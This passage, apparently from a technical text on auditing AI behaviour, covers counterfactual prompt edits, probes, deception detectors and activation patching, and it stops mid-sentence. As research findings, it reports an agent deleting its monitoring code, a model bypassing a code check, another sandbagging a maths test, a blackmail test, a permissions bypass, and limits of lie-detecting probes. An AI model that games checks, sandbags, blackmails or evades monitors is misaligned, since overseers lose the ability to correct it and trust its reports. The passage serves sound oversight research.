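In the hint experiment, the researchers know which cause to look for because they put it there. After a real incident, an auditor has to work out the possible causes. The auditor can then intervene by changing the prompt, or the files and tools that the model works with, and see whether the behaviour changes.

The coding agent that deletes its monitoring code while speeding up a slow program may do so to save time or to avoid oversight. The auditor first writes down both explanations, then looks for a change to the prompt for which they predict different behavior.

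The most obvious edit, an instruction not to delete monitoring code, is a poor choice. A confused agent would learn from it that the code matters, and an evasive agent might obey a direct order for fear of detection. Deletions would probably fall in either case. The instruction might be a useful fix, but it would not reveal the cause. The edits in this table do better:

| Edit | Prediction if the agent wants to save time | Prediction if the agent wants to avoid oversight |
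|---|---|---|
| A timing report shows that the monitor uses almost no time | Deletions fall | Deletions continue |
| Equally slow code that checks the server's temperature replaces the monitor | The agent deletes the new code too | The agent leaves the new code alone |
| Placebo: a timing report covers an unrelated file | No change | No change |

The placebo is needed because models can be sensitive to details of wording and layout unrelated to the hypothesis. Any timing report makes the prompt longer and might draw the agent's attention to performance. If deletions fall as much with the placebo as with the real report, the information about the monitor did not cause the drop. The placebo should therefore match the real edit as closely as possible in length, position and style.

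The auditor should write down the predictions before running the test, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. For instance, if deletions continued despite the timing report, someone who favoured the innocent explanation could say the agent had not read it. The auditor can guard against this by first checking that the agent opens the report and can answer questions about it.

Each version of the task then has to run many times, because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run. It helps to alternate between versions instead of finishing one before starting the next. Otherwise, a change in the model or an outside service halfway through could look like an effect of the edit.

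Rerunning an incident is harder than rerunning a multiple-choice question. The developer must have saved the full exchange and a snapshot of the files from the time of the incident. If the agent used a live website or another company's software, the original responses may no longer be available, and investigators might have to simulate them with a language model. Investigators should confirm that the reconstructed task still produces the behaviour before they edit anything.

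When a run involves hundreds of actions, investigators can restart it from different points to narrow down where to make their edits. Suppose the agent deletes the monitor in half of the runs restarted after it reads a certain file, but almost never in runs restarted before that. Then something around that point affects whether the agent deletes the monitor, and investigators can concentrate their edits there.

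### Comparing the rates

Suppose the agent deletes the monitor in 15 of 30 runs with the placebo and in 6 of 30 with the real timing report. The rate falls from 50% to 20%, a difference of 30 percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of runs of each version, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

The square root is about 0.117, so the interval is 30 ± 23 points, or roughly 7 to 53. The auditor has reasonable evidence that the report reduces deletions, but the reduction could be small or could account for all of them. Thirty more runs on this task would narrow the interval but wouldn't show what the agent does on other programs, so an auditor who wants to make a general claim needs to spread the runs over many tasks.

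Experiments of this size often miss real effects. If an edit lowered the true rate from 50% to 30%, a comparison with 30 runs of each version would have only about a 36% chance of reaching significance at the usual 5% level. The auditor would need about 90 runs of each version for an 80% chance. Finding no significant difference in 30 runs of each is therefore poor evidence that a cue has no effect.

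An auditor who tries many edits runs into the opposite problem. Suppose none of 15 edits has any real effect, and the auditor tests each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54.

The chance is somewhat lower if all the edits share one set of placebo runs, because the tests are then not independent. Fifteen edits is a realistic number. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator runs between 5 and 15 edits for each behaviour it examines.

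The auditor could require stronger evidence from each test by lowering the significance threshold to about 0.3% (5% divided by 15), which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. The fall from 15 to 6 would not pass, since a standard test gives it a p-value of about 1.5%. Alternatively, the auditor could treat the first round as a search and repeat only the most promising edit on fresh runs. If that edit has no effect, the chance of another significant fall is about 2.5%. The second estimate is also more trustworthy, because the edit that did best out of 15 probably had some luck in the first round that the fresh runs would not carry over.

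Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, avoid some of this noise by keeping the response fixed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they can compute how a change to the prompt would alter those probabilities at each point in the response. An auditor could use the same idea to see whether the timing report makes the delete command less likely at the point where the agent issued it. This answers a narrower question, because with the report in the prompt, the agent might have followed a different plan from the beginning and never reached that point.

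### Investigating a model's motives

Researchers have started to use these methods to investigate concerning behaviour whose cause nobody planted, which they call model forensics. In *Model Incrimination* (2026), Kroiz, Singh, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and others built six environments in which AI agents misbehave and tried to find out why. They generated hypotheses by reading the agents' written reasoning and tested them mainly by editing the environment. They could not look up the true cause, so they relied on agreement between independent experiments, which is a sensible standard as long as the experiments do not share a flaw.

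In one case, the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, to add an automatic check to a software library and then save a change of its own. The check looked for a certain kind of error in the library before anyone could save a change. The library already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the model's own change. In 13% of runs, Kimi got around the check without fixing all the errors, which violated its instructions. Its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

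The researchers' main hypothesis was that the model cheated out of laziness. If so, it should cheat less when it had fewer errors to fix, and the cheating rate did fall smoothly as they removed errors. If the model had instead misunderstood what it was supposed to do, it should sometimes give the wrong advice when asked what someone else ought to do in the same situation, but it never did. The smooth decline is stronger evidence for laziness than a single comparison would be, but a model that lost track of its instructions over a long task would show much the same pattern, because tasks with more errors also take longer.

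The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove, which would make the behaviour misalignment rather than a mistake. They let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting that a model with something to hide would choose the narrower review. Kimi was no more likely to choose it after cheating than after fixing every error. The researchers consider this only weak evidence against deliberate wrongdoing, because the model might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or known that it was cheating but been unwilling to hide it.

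In other cases, the model's behaviour depended on how it had read its instructions. DeepSeek-R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test after seeing documentation that described what would happen to its deployment if it scored too well. The researchers found that it often read the documentation as an instruction to underperform. They also concluded that reward hacking is strategic in the most capable models they examined but not in weaker ones.

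In a related investigation, Singh, Kroiz and their advisers asked a later Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email to potential investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed the problem in the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the disclosure rate fell to zero.

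The researchers then tested which aspect of the material mattered. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single edit. Removing either the legal risk or the potential harm to investors lowered it by around 10 points. The rate came close to zero, at about 3%, only when they removed several of these factors together. The model's own explanations would not have revealed this ranking, because it cited many motives at once and ethics was not the one it cited most often.

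Ethical concerns did not fully explain the model's disclosures either. When the researchers changed only the email's recipient, the model disclosed the problem to the company's board 88% of the time, to a regulator 23% and to the company's landlords 11%. A model concerned only with the people under surveillance should have had good reason to tell the regulator. The researchers infer that the recipient's financial stake in the company also mattered.

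The model sometimes remarked that the situation might be a test, so it might act differently in real use. Runs with such a remark had nearly the same disclosure rate as runs without one. This comparison is observational and covers only the evaluation awareness that the model stated. The two rates would be just as similar if the model suspected a test in every run but mentioned it in only a few.

### What a prompt edit leaves open

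Prompts are easy to edit, but it is hard to change only one thing at a time. In a well-known blackmail test, the prompt told models to analyse what their situation implied for their ability to keep pursuing their goals. Hopman and colleagues found that removing this instruction lowered the rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%. The instruction may have raised the rate because it encourages the model to think of itself as having goals, draws attention to the threat of deletion, or makes the scenario look like a story in which the model is supposed to resist. Removing it changes all three at once. The auditor could separate them with further edits, such as an instruction to analyse the situation that does not mention goals, though each new edit may have side effects of its own.

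An edit can also change too little. If an auditor removes a deadline from the instructions but leaves a calendar file showing the same date, the agent may still act under time pressure, and the deadline will seem not to matter. Even a complete edit can have no effect when the model has more than one sufficient reason to act. In the investor email, changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate of disclosure after the researchers removed several other motives. An auditor who tested one factor at a time would have wrongly concluded that the country was irrelevant.

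A successful edit shows that the model's behaviour depends on a cue, but not what inside the model responds to that cue. Suppose the timing report reliably stops the agent from deleting its monitor. The agent may have represented the monitor as slow code and corrected this when it read the report. It may instead have taken the report as a sign that someone was watching the monitor. More edits could distinguish these explanations, for example a report with the same timings from an automatic tool whose output nobody reads. But edits cannot distinguish two models that respond identically to every prompt the auditor tries and differ only in their internal computations.

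## Testing whether information read from activations is used

An auditor with access to a model's weights can look for such differences in its activations, most simply by training a probe, and then check whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Researchers devised the main checks around 2020, using language models far smaller than today's. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have applied similar checks to newer systems.

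### How a linear probe works

Suppose the auditor of the coding agent wants to know whether its activations reveal that it is about to delete the monitor. The auditor collects many runs and records the activation vector h at the same layer and stage of each. Runs that go on to delete the monitor get the label 1, and the rest get 0. A linear probe computes the score

s = w·h + b

for each run, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until runs labelled 1 tend to have high scores. Training changes only the probe, not the agent. The auditor then tests the probe on runs that played no part in its training.

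Raw accuracy can be misleading. If only 1.2% of runs include a deletion, a probe that always predicts "no deletion" is right 98.8% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 means every positive case outranks every negative one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank negative cases above positive ones.

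A high AUROC on new runs shows that a weighted sum of activations can predict deletions. The agent might use this information to decide what to do, but there are other possibilities, each with its own check: the probe might have learned a shortcut, the information might have come straight from the prompt, the same pattern might appear in models that lack the supposed mechanism, or the agent might carry the information without using it.

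### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then made up a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The selectivity of a probe is

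selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A more complex probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the complex probe could memorise almost any labels, its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on parts of speech.

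The control also changed which layer looked best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer, which would help them memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to the control task. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The control therefore rewards pure memorisation and is not much like language. The objection is fair, and it means that a selectivity figure depends on the choice of control. The best control for an audit targets the shortcut the auditor is worried about.

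*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

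The auditor of the coding agent could do the same with deadlines by shuffling the deletion labels separately within the runs that have a deadline and within those that don't. A probe that detected only deadlines would predict the shuffled labels as well as the real ones.

### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found what looked like brain activity reflecting the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because its methods often find plausible explanations in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

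The paper recommends repeating the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network. If there are B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + the number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is just under 5%, and with 100 it is about 1%.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised copies each time. One set of probes used the activations of BERT, a language model released in 2018, to predict whether a film review was positive. These probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the copies only in the middle layers.

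The last set of probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations on their names. Probes on the initial token vectors, before the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing those vectors through random layers reduced the figure to about 38%. Probes did better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. Training had therefore added some geographical structure, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

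Probes do well on random networks because a random layer scrambles its input but preserves most of the information in it. A probe can still detect a word like "awful" after several such layers. If a probe is no more accurate on a trained network than on randomised copies of it, the trained network may still contain and use the information, but the probe's accuracy is not evidence that training put it there.

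If a "deception" probe worked equally well on a randomised copy of the coding agent, it would probably be detecting the words of the prompt. The auditor could check this more easily by training a classifier on the text alone.

The same problem affects other methods. The paper cites reports that researchers found apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder features in random transformers and used intervention-based methods to find circuits in random networks.

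### Matched control models

A stronger result in a trained network than in a random one is weak evidence, because training changes a network in many ways unrelated to the claim being tested. A stricter comparison uses a model trained the same way except for the one factor that supposedly produces the pattern.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues made such comparisons for latent reasoning models in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026). Before answering, these models repeatedly feed the vector they have just computed back in as the next input, instead of writing out their reasoning in words. Each of these vectors is called a latent thought. Since an overseer has no text to read, researchers have tried to decode the latent thoughts.

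Earlier work had found suggestive patterns in two models. Coconut answers questions that require following links through a graph. Its early thoughts seemed to spread probability over several possible next steps, and its later thoughts seemed to concentrate it on steps that lead to the target, like a systematic search. CODI solves arithmetic word problems, and its decoded thoughts often matched the intermediate results, as if it were using a scratchpad.

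Aswal and colleagues reproduced both patterns but found that the feedback loop did not explain them. One control model received the same staged training as Coconut but used learned filler tokens instead of feeding vectors back, and it showed the same search-like pattern. Another kept the feedback but had a disrupted training schedule, and in that model the pattern reversed. On arithmetic, the filler-token model matched intermediate results more often overall than CODI did.

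The researchers also removed the latent thoughts when the models were answering questions, which changed accuracy as follows:

| Model | Graph task | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disrupted training | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Filler-token control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

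Removing Coconut's latent thoughts hardly affected its accuracy on the graph task, where they had looked like a search, but cut its accuracy on arithmetic by more than three quarters. In patching experiments, restoring the thoughts likewise recovered none of Coconut's original behaviour on the graph task but much of it on arithmetic. Whether a model uses its latent thoughts can therefore depend on the task, and the decoded patterns could not have shown this. These models are all versions of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, so the figures may not carry over to larger latent reasoning models.

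### Removing the probed information

Deleting a whole latent thought shows that something in it mattered, without showing what. To test one property, researchers can remove it from the activations and leave the rest as intact as possible. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced this method:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the direction that the probe relies on, in the same way that Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction.
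3. Train a new probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let the model continue from the altered activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

Removing any large set of directions could harm the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They tested BERT, which predicted words with about 94% accuracy when the words were visible in its input. Four of the six properties they studied gave these results:

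| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% (32%) | 264 | 90% | 62% |
| Named entities | 94% (86%) | 133 | 93% | 83% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76% (11%) | 738 | 12% | 7% |

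Parts of speech clearly mattered to BERT's predictions. Where a phrase starts was also easy to decode, but removing that information did not make the predictions worse. The result for dependencies is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random hurt the predictions almost as much.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. But with so few properties, only a correlation of about 0.9 or more would have been statistically significant. The phrase-start result is more convincing, because one clear case is enough to show that a model can carry information without using it.

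That result also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, its accuracy was about 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. BERT seems to make slight use of phrase boundaries when the word is hidden, but not when it is in the input. An auditor who finds that a model doesn't use some information on one task should therefore be cautious about concluding that it never does. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can find.

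A single probe can combine information that the model uses with information that it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B when the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features. They then ranked each feature by how closely its direction matched the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in the feature would shift the model between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

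Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The shared features also did not control honesty. They seem to push the model towards saying "True" whether or not a statement is true. In one test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, without making the model more accurate.

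### When probes and interventions disagree

A probe can also fail to detect information the model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count the objects in simple images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats each as a token, and produces its answer from an additional summary token. Huang and Chang compared probes for the total count with the effects of patching activations between images.

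| Activations | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Object patches, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, middle layers | Yes, around 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

In the middle layers, moving the activation for one object from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though a probe could barely read the count from that activation. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention was still collecting partial information from the object patches at this stage. By the final layers, the summary token already contained the information needed for the answer, and the count in the object patches no longer affected the answer, even though a probe could now read it.

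The study covers a single model on an artificial task, but it gives a reason not to treat a failed probe as proof that information is absent or unimportant. An auditor who tested only the places where a probe succeeded would have missed the middle-layer object patches.

Simple usage statistics can be as misleading as probes. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. To shrink a model, developers often remove the experts that seem least important, judging by how often the router selects them, how much weight it gives them or how large their activations are. *From Observation to Intervention*, a 2026 study by Engmann, Adriano and Giese, tested whether such statistics predict the effect of intervening on an expert.

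None of them did in three models, once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The effects were all smaller than 0.17 standard deviations across 60 combinations of statistic and layer. The researchers found one significant effect, in the last expert layer of one model, when they used the router's weight for the individual token instead of an average over many tokens. This suggests the experiment was sensitive enough to detect a real relationship.

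Developers have still removed experts successfully using these statistics. Engmann and colleagues explain that the early layers contain so much duplication that almost any method of choosing which experts to remove would work. A successful removal is therefore poor evidence for the reasoning behind it unless the developer has also tried removing experts at random.

### Deception probes

Researchers have tested deception probes more thoroughly in 2026, with mixed results. Much depends on how the models came to lie.

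In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) argue that many earlier tests used models that may not have been lying. A model trained to state a falsehood might believe it, or might repeat it without any sense that it is false. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed that they believed something they would deny. One model, for example, believed that its user was female and used feminine word endings when translating the user's sentences into French. When asked, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

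The researchers tested two probes and a classifier based on the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers. All three worked fairly well on models that had been told to lie, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers correctly identified, so guessing scores 0.5.) On models trained to lie, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours the judge because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

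Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code that set the alarm threshold in a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. After the correction, the probe caught 73%.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results on eight models with hidden goals. The researchers deleted each model's written reasoning, asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and applied a probe to the activations. The median AUROC was 0.91. At a false-alarm rate of at most 2%, the probe detected a median of 43% of the lies. The probe performed worst on a model that deliberately underperformed at maths.

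These results conflict less than they seem to. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks cases, whereas balanced accuracy also depends on where the researchers set the threshold. A probe can rank lies above honest answers and still miss most of the lies if the threshold is too high. The two studies also tested different models.

Even a probe that works may not detect what its name suggests. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains probes on identical statements that follow an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. It concludes that the probes detect intent rather than particular content, but a probe could also succeed on the training data by detecting which instruction the model had received. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found that the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues often flagged honest text as deceptive when it shared surface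 features with deceptive text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier probes on role-play and notes that they differ mainly in their training data.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives the clearest example of how training data can change a probe's meaning. In a simple game, a model knows a secret value, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. Suppose a researcher trains a "truth" probe only on conversations with allies. In those conversations the true value is always the same as the answer the model should give, so the probe could learn either one. With a rival the two are always opposite, which means that

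AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

On a model that lied to rivals every time, the probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.006. When Jayabahu trained a new probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, it scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth could still be read from the activations, so the first probe's low score didn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. That probe had been tracking something closer to the expected answer. The game is very simple, and the prompt states the secret value, so the second probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt. The example still shows that a low score can come from the labels rather than the model.

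### What a probe is still good for when it fails a check

A probe that fails one of these checks can still be a useful alarm, but how the auditor can use it depends on which check it failed.

If the probe does no better than one trained on a randomised network, a classifier that reads the text will probably work equally well without access to the weights. If the probe has low selectivity, it may have memorised features of the training runs, such as which project the agent was working on. It could still be reliable on those projects, but the auditor should test it on others before using it more widely. If removing the information leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, the probe can still flag runs for review, but suppressing its direction in the deployed agent would be pointless.

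Information that a model does not use can still be valuable to an overseer. For example, if a model gives a false answer but its activations contain the true one, a probe might recover the true answer even if the model did not use it to produce the lie.

Even a fairly good probe produces many false positives when lies are rare. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are lies, and that a probe detects 43% of them and wrongly flags 2% of honest answers. In 10,000 answers, it would flag 43 of the 100 lies and 198 of the 9,900 honest answers, so about one flag in six would be correct. The probe could save a reviewer a lot of reading, but a single flag would not be enough to conclude that the model had lied.

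Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be useful alongside other auditing tools, even if they detect something that only tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal. The researchers consider the weak hope still plausible but the strong one well beyond current methods.

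### Tools that describe activations in words

An investigator must decide what to look for before training a probe. Some newer tools instead describe whatever is in the activations. The features of a sparse autoencoder have short labels. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what the model is planning. A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation.

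In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these tools help to explain behaviour. For this they needed a large collection of odd behaviours with causes that someone had checked. They built an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which has four steps:

1. The pipeline runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
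2. An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour.
3. The investigator makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, one after another. After each edit the pipeline collects 30 new responses, and a separate model answers the yes-or-no question for each of them.
4. An AI judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the pipeline keeps only those with high scores.

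An investigator asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained this error, so the original names had evidently caused it.

The researchers then turned the edits into a prediction test. An AI predictor saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. In the true cases the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and in the false cases by no more than 15. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of the three tools, which read the model's activations but could not alter them. The AUROCs on 1,294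 cases from Gemma were:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The tools did not help on a second model, Qwen3 8B, either. Allowing more calls did not help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions for each tool.

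### Why the tools did not help

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. Opus changed its answer in about 8% to 16% of cases, depending on the tool, but the changes introduced about as many errors as they corrected. The natural-language autoencoder mostly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one.

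Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools rarely describe causal relationships. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but the predictor could already see both in the conversation. Among 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly described the causal link for only 3. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed behaviour and 30% of those that did not, but adding these clues to a prediction based on the conversation improved the AUROC by only 0.001.

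Some of the autoencoder's descriptions were misleading. In one case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the website Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and it stopped using the name when the investigator changed that setting. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor that read them wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name. The predictor without the autoencoder had noticed the default setting, which appeared in the conversation.

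All three tools had helped in earlier experiments, in which investigators tried to uncover hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. They may have helped because such training leaves conspicuous traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on a narrow subject strongly biases its activations, and that researchers can work out the subject from those biases. A concept that is active but appears nowhere in the prompt is an obvious clue to the hidden behaviour. In the CHIVE cases, the cause was already in the prompt, among hundreds of other words.

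A common defence of these tools is that they suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped researchers find the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, which could not have seen the published explanations, and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, each model's first three guesses included the right cause at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to show that the tools never produce a surprising idea, but they suggest that finding a plausible hypothesis is often easier than testing it.

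The researchers also used the CHIVE experiments to train models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved greatly and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that the models used special knowledge of their own internal states. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used the pipeline to produce training data from a newer model, Qwen3.6 27B.

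### Where the tools might still help

An important limitation of the test is that anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment and doesn't need a tool to predict the result. One of the study's authors makes this point in a reply published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the paper. He thought the tools could plausibly have helped, and he now considers them less useful and reliable than he did before. But he expects interpretability to be most valuable where behavioural tests are infeasible.

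One of his examples is a model that refrains from seriously harming someone because it has realised, without saying so, that it is being tested. Researchers could in principle make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, but it is very hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model has the chance to kill someone. Another example is a model that knowingly gives answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice.

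This is a reasonable argument for continuing to develop the tools, but it gives auditors little reason to trust them yet. When auditors cannot check an answer by other means, they must judge the tool's reliability from cases they can check. CHIVE is one of the few large collections of such cases from ordinary use. However, its behaviours are mostly simple, and a model might represent a plan to fool a grader more distinctly than a confusion over variable names.

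The result matters for the reports that Anthropic publishes with new models, which often cite these tools. One report stated that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it thought this was wrong. That is a causal claim, and they recommend treating such claims as only suggestive when they rest on a tool's output. They also want the reports to state how much an investigator could have learned from the transcript alone. To test the claim about the bypass properly, an investigator would have to change how the model viewed it, by editing the prompt or the activations, and see whether the model still bypassed the permissions.

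## Changing activations to test for a cause

Researchers who edit activations have to choose where to make the change, what value to insert and which output to measure. The main techniques are ablation, activation patching and steering. They differ mostly in where the new value comes from, which affects what the result can show.

### Ablation

To ablate a component, an investigator runs the model on a set of prompts, replaces the component's output with a value that carries less information about the prompt, and compares the model's behaviour with its behaviour in unaltered runs. Researchers commonly use one of three replacements:

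- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different prompt, drawn at random.

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it is not always neutral. If a component's output is usually close to 10, later layers may rely on that value, and zero ablation removes it along with any information the output carries about the prompt. Mean ablation keeps the steady part, though the average may be a value that no real prompt produces. Resampling always uses a realistic value, but that value may conflict with the rest of the run, so resampling can add false information as well as remove true information.

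The two-unit network described earlier shows the difference. Its output copies unit a, which copies a coin flip (1 for heads, 0 for tails). Zero ablation of a makes the answer wrong on every heads flip and changes nothing on tails, so an investigator might wrongly conclude that a matters only for heads. Resampling replaces a with its value from another flip, and accuracy falls to 50% for both heads and tails. Mean ablation sets a to 1/2, so the output becomes 1/2, which stands for neither heads nor tails.

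The choice of reference set also affects what an ablation removes. Suppose the auditor of the coding agent ablates a component by replacing its activation with the average over tasks that all have a deadline. That average still carries the information that there is a deadline, so the ablation removes only what differs between those tasks. Joshi and colleagues therefore say that such an experiment supports a claim about the effect of the chosen ablation.

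### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the new value from a matched run:

1. The investigator writes two prompts that differ only in the feature of interest, ideally with the same number of tokens so that positions line up.
2. The model runs on both, and the investigator saves the activations.
3. The model runs on one prompt again, with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the other run. The rest of the network computes as usual.
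4. The investigator measures how far the output has moved from one run's result towards the other's.

Researchers usually call one run clean and the other corrupted, and report

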